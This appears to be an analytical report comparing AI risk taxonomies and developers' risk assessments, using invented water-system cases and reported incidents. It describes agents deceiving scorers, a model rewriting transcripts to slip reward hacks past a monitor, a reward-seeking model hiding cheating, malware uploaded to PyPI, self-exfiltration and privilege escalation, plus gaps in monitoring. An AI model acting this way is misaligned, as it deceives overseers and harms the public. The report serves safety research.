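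The 2026 report describes three features of an AI system's surroundings that affect how likely and how severe a loss of control would be: criticality (how important the systems it deals with are), access (the resources and channels through which it can act) and permissions (what it has authority to do). The same features apply just as well to harm without loss of control. The cooling agent did so much damage because a town depended on the reservoir, the agent could operate the pumps, and nobody had limited how much water it could draw.

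Bengio and colleagues judged from evidence published before December 2025 that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. That evidence predates the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which agents worked together for days without their developer noticing. People eventually shut the agents out, so the attack wouldn't meet the definition of loss of control.

### Two lists that start from the harm

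The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a set of commitments that AI developers can sign. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The EU's AI Act uses that term for risks of large-scale harm from such models, whereas Bengio and colleagues use it for the effects of deploying AI widely across society.

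According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers must always assess four specified risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

They must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that the code's examples include major accidents and threats to critical sectors.

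A takeover therefore falls under a category that every developer must consider. A reckless agent that empties a country's reservoirs would threaten a critical sector, which the code covers only through the general duty to look for other risks. A developer that didn't think of water systems might never assess the case. The four specified risks also include both a capability, cyber offence, and a situation, loss of control, so an agent that breaks into a water company to cut a bill could fall under either or both.

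The code also obscures the role of the company that uses the agent. The chapter applies to model developers, not AI systems, so the company that connected the agent to the pumps has no duties under it unless it also developed the model.

The code's reporting rules, by contrast, apply regardless of why the AI acted. According to the law firm BCLP, developers must report to the EU's AI Office within two days if a model has caused a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. If the town's supply suffered lasting damage, the developer would have to report it in versions A, C and D.

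The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation with mostly wealthy members, goes furthest in leaving out motive. OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) separates actual from potential harm:

| | Terms, from less to more serious |
|---|---|
| Harm has happened | AI incident, serious AI incident, AI disaster |
| Harm could happen | AI hazard, serious AI hazard |

An incident is an event in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, according to the definition quoted by the blog beSpacific. OECD's *Name it to tame it* lists the harms that count: injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is something that could plausibly lead to harm. According to the trade body techUK, a serious hazard is one that "could plausibly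 lead to" a serious incident or a disaster.

Anyone can apply these terms on the day of an event, because nobody has to find out what the agent knew, but very different things end up sharing a label. The OECD's online monitor uses AI to label news stories, and its labels aren't official OECD views. In *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report*, the monitor labelled Anthropic's concerns about what an unreleased model might do a hazard, because harm was plausible but had not happened. In *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident*, it gave the same label to OpenAI's decision to close a team.

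### The cooling cases in all six

The classifications below assume that the company didn't intend any of the harm. Some categories apply only to very large harms, so the table shows where each case would go if its harm were large enough.

| | Version A: drains the reservoir | Version B: overrides one lock, then restores it | Version C: takes over the utility | Version D: misreads a sensor and floods a district |
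|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Rogue AIs (proxy gaming), or organisational risks if managers ignored warnings | No clear category | Rogue AIs (power-seeking) | Organisational risks |
| Slattery and colleagues | Caused by AI; intentional if the agent expected the drought; subdomain 7.1 | Caused by AI; intentional; subdomain 7.1 | Caused by AI; intentional; subdomain 7.1 | Caused by AI; unintentional; subdomain 7.3 |
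| Shah and colleagues | Misalignment if the agent knew, mistake if it didn't | Unclear, because no harm followed | Misalignment | Mistake |
| Bengio and colleagues | Malfunction, but neither part fits | Malfunction (misaligned behaviour), but neither part fits | Malfunction: loss of control, if nobody can recover the utility | Malfunction: reliability |
| EU code of practice | Other systemic risk (critical sectors) | None | Loss of control | Other systemic risk (major accidents) |
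| OECD | Incident | Hazard if harm was plausible | Incident, since it disrupts the management of infrastructure | Incident |

Version D is the easiest to place, because researchers have long had names for errors that nobody wanted and every row has a reasonable category for it. Version C is also fairly easy. Version A is hard to place, for reasons that differ in almost every row. Its category depends on what the agent knew, what managers knew, or how the definition treats foreseen damage.

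Version B is nearly absent from these taxonomies because most of them focus on harm, and task-scoped escalation often causes none. It may still be the most useful early warning, since the agent has learned that it can override locks. A company that recorded only what these taxonomies cover might file nothing until the agent did something worse.

The attack on Hugging Face, a real event, is just as hard to classify. Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme would put it under rogue AIs, since the agents pursued a score to an extreme and tried to deceive the scorer. Shah and colleagues would probably count it as misalignment, because many agents knew they were acting out of bounds. It probably wasn't a structural risk, even though the agents cooperated, because nearly all the attackers ran on one research model, and changing that model's alignment would probably have prevented most of the attack. By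 the OECD's definition, it was an incident regardless of what the agents wanted.

Slattery and colleagues' MIT repository counts a product as deployed once end users, not just developers, are using it. OpenAI was testing its agents, so by that definition the attack happened before deployment. Intentional harms by AI before deployment account for less than 2% of the risks coded in the repository. Published taxonomies give little coverage to the stage at which the most serious incident so far took place, perhaps on the assumption that a model under test couldn't reach anyone outside the company.

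### Where a reckless catastrophe has no clear box

In one version of the earlier case, an agent that already runs a country's water supply drains the reservoirs, and thousands of people die before an operator switches it off with one command.

Hendrycks and colleagues' categories split the case between proxy gaming and organisational failure. Under Shah and colleagues' areas, it is either misalignment or a mistake, and their plan doesn't cover mistakes. The deaths don't fit Bengio and colleagues' definition of loss of control, because control was easy to regain. None of the EU code's specified risks covers the case. Only the OECD's scheme classifies it firmly, as a disaster or at least a serious incident, but that classification includes nothing about the agent.

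A catastrophe that spreads is also hard to classify. When the agent releases a self-copying program to meet its deadline, the program is out of anyone's control, but it may be simple software rather than an AI system, and the agent's run has ended. Read literally, "AI systems operate outside of anyone's control" describes neither the program nor the agent. The repository's subdomain 7.2, on dangerous capabilities, fits better. It includes mass harm from AI systems that have such capabilities, whether the cause is a malicious person, a misaligned system or a failure, so placing a case there reveals little about why the harm happened.

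These gaps are partly deliberate, because a list with a box for every combination of motive, method and harm would be too long to use. The gaps matter because people use the lists to decide what to look for. A developer that checks its models for loss of control, cyber offence and unreliable answers could miss an agent that follows instructions and gets the facts right but takes no account of who needs the water.

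### Intent, mechanism or accountability

Sorting by intent is most useful for deciding how much to trust an agent after it causes harm. If the agent knew about the harm and went ahead, better information won't make it safe. But most schemes offer only two levels of intent. Reckless cases fall between wanting a harm and not foreseeing it, so these schemes have to group them with one or the other. A middle level, such as knowledge or recklessness in the Model Penal Code, would fix much of this problem.

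It wouldn't provide the evidence, though. A regulator that has to choose a category in two days won't know what the agent was thinking. Even with OpenAI's transcripts, Wijk and colleagues couldn't tell some of the Hugging Face agents' motives apart.

Sorting cases by who is accountable avoids guessing about the AI's motives. Critch and Russell's types also avoid this, since they depend on who created the AI and what those people expected. Sorting by accountability suits reckless harm because somebody could usually have foreseen the danger, and the law can impose duties on a company but not on an agent. Its main weakness, which Critch and Russell's types share, is that it can't distinguish an indifferent AI from one seeking takeover. It also requires deciding who is responsible. The EU chapter assigns responsibility to the developer, which makes sense for a flaw that appears wherever the model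 is used. In the cooling case, though, the company that gave the agent unlimited use of the pumps could have fixed the problem more easily.

Some taxonomies sort cases by mechanism, meaning how the agent's actions led to the harm. Hendrycks and colleagues do this when they list proxy gaming and power-seeking separately, and Bengio and colleagues do it when they explain how misalignment arises. One cause they describe is goal misspecification, in which the goal someone gives an AI is an imperfect proxy for what they want. Another is goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI draws the wrong general lesson from its training, like the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin.

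These causes don't distinguish reckless action from a takeover, since the same misspecified cooling target lies behind versions A and C. The versions differ in how that target led to harm: in version A the agent used pumps it already controlled, and in version C it took control from other people. Reliable logs usually show which happened.

Reckless cases are therefore best sorted first by the route to the harm. A reckless agent does its damage with the access it has, so criticality, access and permissions explain most of how bad the outcome was and suggest what to limit. This ordering would work less well for a scheming agent, because its past actions might all look harmless and its intent matters more than anything in the logs.

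An incident report on version A could record that the agent lowered a cooling bill using pumps it had permission to run, that it gained no new access, and that a town depended on the reservoir. It could also record that one manager had received a warning and that nobody yet knows whether the agent understood it. The water authority could cap the pumps the same day, and a court could consider the manager's warning later. Whether the agent understood the warning could remain undecided until someone had rerun the agent.

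## How AI developers' risk assessments draw the line

How an AI company classifies a case affects what happens next. Suppose the developer learns that its cooling agent drained the reservoir. If the safety team calls this misalignment, researchers look for the cause in training, someone estimates how likely a much worse incident is, and managers see that estimate before they release the next model. If the team calls it an honest mistake, engineers work on the agent's reliability, and the estimate of catastrophic risk doesn't change.

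Anthropic has explained in several public risk reports where it draws this line, and it has moved the line along the way.

### Which mistakes Anthropic counts

In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 that also covered Opus 4.1, Anthropic (2025) considered its evidence strongly reassuring about harms that need a long series of reliable, undetected steps, but less so about harms from one-off actions. Reckless harm often comes from a single action. An agent can open a floodgate without a hidden plan, so researchers who test whether a model can keep a secret over many steps learn little about whether it would open one.

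In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, the company named the threat "sabotage". It meant that a model with powerful access inside an organisation tampers with that organisation's systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave three reasons why a model might do this:

- It pursues dangerous goals strategically and persistently.
- It pursues such goals occasionally, in some situations.
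- It makes "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations".

The third reason would cover an agent like the one in version D, which misread a sensor, if it made a similar error while running safety tests at an AI company. "Sabotage" is an odd word for such an error, since it normally implies intent.

The threat model in Anthropic's April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview covered actions that go against Claude's constitution, the document that describes how Anthropic's models should behave, and other self-evidently undesirable actions. It covered them whether the model intended the extra risk or caused it as a side effect of a misaligned action. It excluded intentional misuse and no longer included "honest mistakes".

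This puts the line in much the same place as the definitions used here. The threat model includes an agent that knows about the town and drains the reservoir without wanting the drought, but excludes a well-intentioned agent with a false reading. The negligent agent, which never opened the folder with the warning, is harder to place.

Excluding honest mistakes requires working out what the model believed. Anthropic has little confidence that any frontier model's written reasoning fully and accurately shows how it reasons. It also found a technical error that had let the scoring software see the model's reasoning in about 8% of training episodes. A model trained that way might learn to write reasoning that scores well. Anthropic doesn't know whether the error had a significant effect, but the error weakens the written reasoning as evidence, and that reasoning is the most obvious evidence for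 telling an honest mistake from a reckless action.

### How recklessness came out as "very low" risk

A model causes harm only if it attempts something harmful and the attempt succeeds. In April, Anthropic therefore estimated separately how likely Mythos Preview was to make such an attempt and how likely Anthropic's monitoring and security were to stop it. The company rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

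Anthropic knew by then that the model sometimes took misaligned actions to get difficult tasks done. It didn't think this implied a significantly higher risk of very harmful actions, mainly because it saw no sign that the model consistently pursued dangerous goals. It considered the behaviour mostly an accident of training, in which the model had generalised wrongly from its tasks. Anthropic saw no reason to expect this kind of misalignment to be strategic, covert or consistent across situations, so it expected the harm to be less severe.

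That reasoning works well against strategic takeover, which needs a consistent aim, but less well against reckless misalignment, because an agent without consistent aims can still do great damage once. Anthropic partly recognised this. It thought the main danger was that a situation would reliably trigger a rare misaligned action and also give the agent a good opportunity to have a large impact. It expected this to be rare but possible. It may become less rare as companies give agents harder work, because agents with wide access to important systems will meet more obstacles, and obstacles seem to trigger this behaviour.

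Anthropic still treated the recklessness as something to fix. It added training environments that tempt the model to escalate its privileges, destroy things while cleaning up or working around a problem, or go beyond the scope of its task, and penalise it when it does. Some start after the bad action has happened, so that the model learns to admit what went wrong and avoid making things worse. The environments give no reward for finishing the task, which removes one incentive to misbehave in less visible ways.

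The company also tested whether its monitoring would detect bad habits forming in training. The monitoring flagged about 90% of a set of realistic reward hacks often enough to raise a severe alarm. It was unreliable at detecting models that completed only the graded part of a task, or that stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it. When Mythos Preview rewrote the transcripts to look less suspicious, it got none of the hacks past the alarm in one attempt, but got about 40% past with up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning. Anthropic considers the 50-attempt test unrealistically hard because it doesn't train models against the monitor.

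### The August formula

Anthropic defined misalignment more precisely in its August 2026 report, and the blogger thezvi quotes the definition in a review of the report. Misalignment is a property of a specific computation that a model performs in a given context. The computation is misaligned if it could plausibly influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or inconsistent with the model's constitution.

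On this definition, a single reckless act is enough, even without proof that the model has a lasting goal. Honest mistakes still don't count. thezvi reports that Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, pointed out a gap. An AI that isn't misaligned could be careless when starting other agents or training a new model, and the result could be misaligned.

Anthropic then broke down the total risk, by which it means the expected catastrophic harm from misaligned computations that its safeguards fail to prevent. In words, the breakdown is

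$$\text{total risk} = \text{covered} + \text{uncovered} + \text{engineered}$$

$$\text{covered} = \text{known} + \text{unknown pervasive} + \text{unknown context-dependent}$$

and each of the three covered parts is a product:

$$\text{chance it exists} \times \text{expected harm if it does} \times \text{fraction of harm not prevented}$$

- Covered risk runs through one of eight pathways that Anthropic lists, and uncovered risk runs through any other.
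- Engineered misalignment is misalignment that a person or an AI put there on purpose, for instance by poisoning training data. The covered and uncovered parts include only misalignment that arose without anyone intending it.
- Known misalignment is a kind that Anthropic has reason to think its models have.
- Pervasive misalignment shows up across a broad range of situations. Context-dependent misalignment needs conditions narrow enough that testing could miss them. Both unknown parts include only misalignment severe enough to contribute to one of the eight pathways.

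Anthropic's estimates for the covered parts come out roughly as follows.

| | Chance it exists | Expected harm if it does | Fraction not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen it | Low | Low |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low | No separate estimate | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low, combined with the harm | Low, combined with the chance | Low |

The reckless behaviour of the Mythos models belongs in the first row, where the chance is high, so the result depends on the other two estimates. Anthropic's case for low expected harm is largely that its models do nothing worse than try too hard at their assigned tasks. But the water utility takeover in version C shows that the damage isn't limited just because an agent is pursuing its assigned task. Thezvi similarly worries that Anthropic is too reassured when misaligned actions serve a task.

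The last column relies on repetition. Anthropic argues that a model inclined to cause harm would probably try more than once, that many of the attempts would happen where monitors can see them, and that staff would notice at least one and respond. Suppose the monitors catch any single attempt 5% of the time. The chance of catching at least one attempt in 100 is

$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 0.994$$

so an agent that needs 100 attempts is almost certain to get caught. If one attempt is enough, the chance is 5%, and catching it afterwards may be too late. Anthropic limits the argument to harms that people can reverse. For irreversible harms it concentrates on two pathways, a model copying itself out of the company and a model running unmonitored inside it. A drained reservoir or a self-copying program that has already spread fits neither argument.

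**An experiment on score-seeking.** For the same report, Anthropic deliberately trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek reward on any task. According to thezvi, the model often went to great lengths to score well when it could see something like a grader, including in ways its training hadn't covered. If researchers said they would check for cheating, it often tried to hide the cheating or override the monitor. When nothing resembled a grader, it still behaved well. This is some reassurance that score-seeking doesn't automatically become a general wish to do harm. But it also shows that a model can start working against its overseers with no aim beyond the score, so it is risky to treat score-seeking as mere overeagerness.

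### What the eight pathways leave out

The April update listed six pathways, leaving out harm through outside customers because Anthropic had released Mythos Preview only to a small group. The August list has eight, as it did in February. Thezvi objects that the threat model is about intentional harm and neglects AIs that cause incidental harm while pursuing something else. He calls many of the pathways "cartoonish" in the villainy they require, and points out that most of what went wrong at OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face was incidental, including damage to its own training process.

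His objection is a fair criticism of how the pathways are worded, but a less fair one of the definitions, because by his own paraphrase Anthropic counts expected harm whether or not the model intends it. Most of the pathways could also start with a reckless agent, as the invented examples in this table show.

| Pathway | How a reckless agent might cause it |
|---|---|
| 1. Doing safety research badly across the board | It does shallow work because graders accept it |
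| 2. Undermining particular safety research | It edits one safety test so that its own task passes |
| 3. Hiding flaws in code to help future misaligned models | Hard to imagine, since the aim is part of the description |
| 4. Poisoning the training data of future models | It invents thousands of examples to fill a quota |
| 5. Copying itself out and operating on its own | It moves to an outside server to escape a limit on computing |
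| 6. Running unmonitored inside the company for a long time | It starts a copy of itself to get around a rate limit |
| 7. Undermining research at other large AI developers | It tampers with a customer's experiment to meet a deadline |
| 8. Undermining decisions in major governments | It makes up figures for a briefing because the real ones are late |

The larger gap is that the pathways cover harm only in certain settings. Seven involve AI development or an AI's escape from control, and the other involves major governments. The list leaves out the agent that drains a country's reservoirs while running its water system and the agent that releases a self-copying program to meet a deadline.

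Anthropic assesses such cases only as part of the uncovered risk, and in a single step, by claiming that its threat modelling is sufficient. It argues, roughly, that it searched for further ways misalignment could lead to catastrophe, found these eight, and has a good case against each. The April update has about nine pages on the six named pathways and about one on all the others.

Thezvi rejects this step because Anthropic built its safeguards with the eight pathways in mind, so their success against those eight is weak evidence that they would handle a ninth. He would give the list more weight if it were a "held out test set", meaning examples that the designers hadn't used. That is a strong objection to any argument from a list, though nobody can test safeguards against dangers that no one has thought of. Outsiders could partly address the problem by writing new pathways, if Anthropic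 then reported how its existing safeguards handle them before changing anything.

Some reckless disasters are also too small for these reports to cover. In February, Anthropic said it generally uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". A dam failure that killed thousands of people probably wouldn't qualify. The company says it handles other risks through its usage policy and other research. It addresses legal thresholds for catastrophe, such as the one in California's frontier AI law, in separate documents. So a "low" rating doesn't cover every disaster that an Anthropic model could cause.

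### Why the rating went up

Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low" in August, as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported. The company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but recent cybersecurity incidents had made it less certain.

Thezvi points out that the arithmetic leads to "low" anyway, because Anthropic rated the engineered part of the risk "low" and a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. Anthropic also rated the uncovered part "low". So the covered pathways, which Anthropic analysed in the most detail, contribute least to the total, and most of the estimated risk comes from the parts with the least developed arguments. This inference is tentative because the reports don't define the ratings numerically. Thezvi would have been inclined to say "medium".

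### An incident that tested the line

After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic had to decide what counted as an honest mistake. Claude Mythos 5 had worked hard to publish malicious software on PyPI, the main site where programmers share Python code. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation. If that belief explained what it did, the upload was an honest mistake and fell outside the threat model.

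Anthropic decided that it didn't, and said the misalignment in this incident concerned it most. The model had clear evidence that it was on the real internet, and its actions were consistent with knowing this. When researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions.

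This is close to rerunning a case with the false belief corrected. The harm continued, so the false belief can't fully explain it. The result fits the *Model Penal Code*'s definition of recklessness, because the model registered a substantial risk and carried on, but it doesn't show that the model was certain its target was real. Anthropic published the transcript so that others can check its interpretation.

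If Anthropic had taken the model's reasoning at face value, the most worrying of the three incidents would have counted as a failure to configure a test properly. The decision not to do so also went against the company's interest, which makes it more credible.

### Which incidents come to light

Anthropic monitors much of its employees' use of its models. According to thezvi, it looks for severe violations of what the user wanted, deception, deliberate sabotage, attempts to weaken security or avoid observation, and anything that contributes to one of the eight pathways. The first category includes reckless actions outside those pathways, so the monitoring is broader than the risk estimate built on it.

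The monitoring also has gaps. A second stage of filtering cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of the cases Anthropic measured, it also discarded most of the real problems. People then review around 50 cases a week. The monitors skip any step in which the model uses no tools, on the assumption that these steps can't do damage. That assumption is reasonable for catching recklessness, which does its damage through actions, but not for catching a scheming model, which could use those steps to plan or to persuade someone.

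Anthropic found the incidents it disclosed in July only when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after events at OpenAI. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a further incident, which the UK's AI Security Institute reported on August 4 from its own tests. Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access in those tests and used it to take a series of unauthorised actions. Anthropic hadn't yet reviewed those transcripts when it published the August risk report.

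Outsiders have had trouble getting details. In August, members of the US Congress led by Representative Greg Casar asked Anthropic about the July incidents, and the company replied two weeks later. A follow-up letter from Casar's office lists questions that the company hadn't fully answered, including which models, tests and dates the 141,006 runs covered, whether the three incidents were the only ones, and what the models' reasoning showed. The letter also asks how an Anthropic model tried to obtain funds and how close it came. That answer would help classify the attempt, since money is useful for almost any goal. Without the transcript, nobody outside the company can tell whether the model was trying to get the money for one step of an exercise or for something broader.

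### What can stop a release

A poor rating doesn't automatically stop a release. In February, Anthropic rated each of its priority risks, then argued that its work passed a "societal cost-benefit test" because staying in business lets it do beneficial things. It distinguishes between the risk its models add to that of other companies' models and the risk if every developer behaved as it does. The distinction is sensible, but it lets a company continue at a risk level it wouldn't want for the whole industry.

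In August, Anthropic also disclosed Model 2, an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Axios reported that the company has no plan to release it but isn't slowing development broadly. Thezvi suggests several possible reasons for holding it back, including its specialisation for internal work, so the decision isn't clear evidence that the risk assessment blocked anything. The assessment did affect the rollout. Staff reviewed the model before internal use and first deployed it only where controls were better. The review was short and rested mostly on discussions among the people involved and tests of earlier versions.

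Outside review could make the ratings harder to skew. In April, Anthropic changed its policy so that its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can request an external review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, explains how these reviews work. The trust didn't request one for the August report.

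METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's February claim that the risk from models automating research was very low. METR had access to non-public material and still concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim. METR didn't review the misalignment section, so its finding doesn't count directly against that section's rating, but the two sections share a format and a scale. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, values the risk reports for their transparency but notes that they still rely largely on what the company reports about itself. It also worries that other developers will use Anthropic's policy change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

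### OpenAI and Google DeepMind start from capability

The other two large developers base their frameworks mainly on what a model can do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development as well.

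These thresholds don't depend on motive, so they cover some reckless cases. A model able to write a devastating self-copying program would cross the cybersecurity threshold whether it might release it for a criminal, for its own ends or to meet a deadline. The reservoir case crosses none of the thresholds, because running pumps takes no dangerous skill. OpenAI also lists areas in that version that it studies without setting thresholds, such as acting autonomously over long periods, hiding abilities and undermining safeguards. These are closer to the warning signs of strategic takeover than to those of recklessness.

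In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind addresses misalignment by asking whether a model understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. If so, the model needs additional safeguards, and DeepMind suggests automated monitoring of its written reasoning as a starting point. This tests for an agent that might work against its overseers, but it could miss a reckless agent that is able to cause harm, such as draining a reservoir, without hiding anything from its operators.

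Both companies revise these documents, so anyone deciding a current case should check the version in force. They should also check whether the developer sets a limit on the damage an agent can do with permissions it already has. A capability threshold doesn't set that limit, because the same model can do far more damage controlling a dam than working in an office.
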